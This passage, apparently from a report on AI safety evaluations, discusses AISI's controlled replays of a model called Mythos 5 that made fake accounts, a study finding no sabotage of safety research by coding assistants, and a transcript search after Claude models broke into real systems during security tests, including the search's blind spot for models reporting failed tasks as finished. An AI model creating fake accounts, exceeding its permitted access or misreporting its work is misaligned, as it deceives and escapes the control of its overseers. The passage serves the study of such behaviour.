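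Readers could make the same mistake with the story of Mythos 5 and its fake accounts, and AISI says it cherry-picked the passages of reasoning it prints for clarity. But AISI also ran replays in which it changed the model's information in controlled steps, counted the results over hundreds of runs and compared several models, which answers much of the objection. The results also look less like a hidden plot than the anecdote does, since the researchers think the model was most likely trying to finish its assigned task.

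Searches that find no new cases are a useful check on the anecdotes. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts after Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. The larger search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could not count more ordinary dishonesty, such as a model reporting a failed task as finished.
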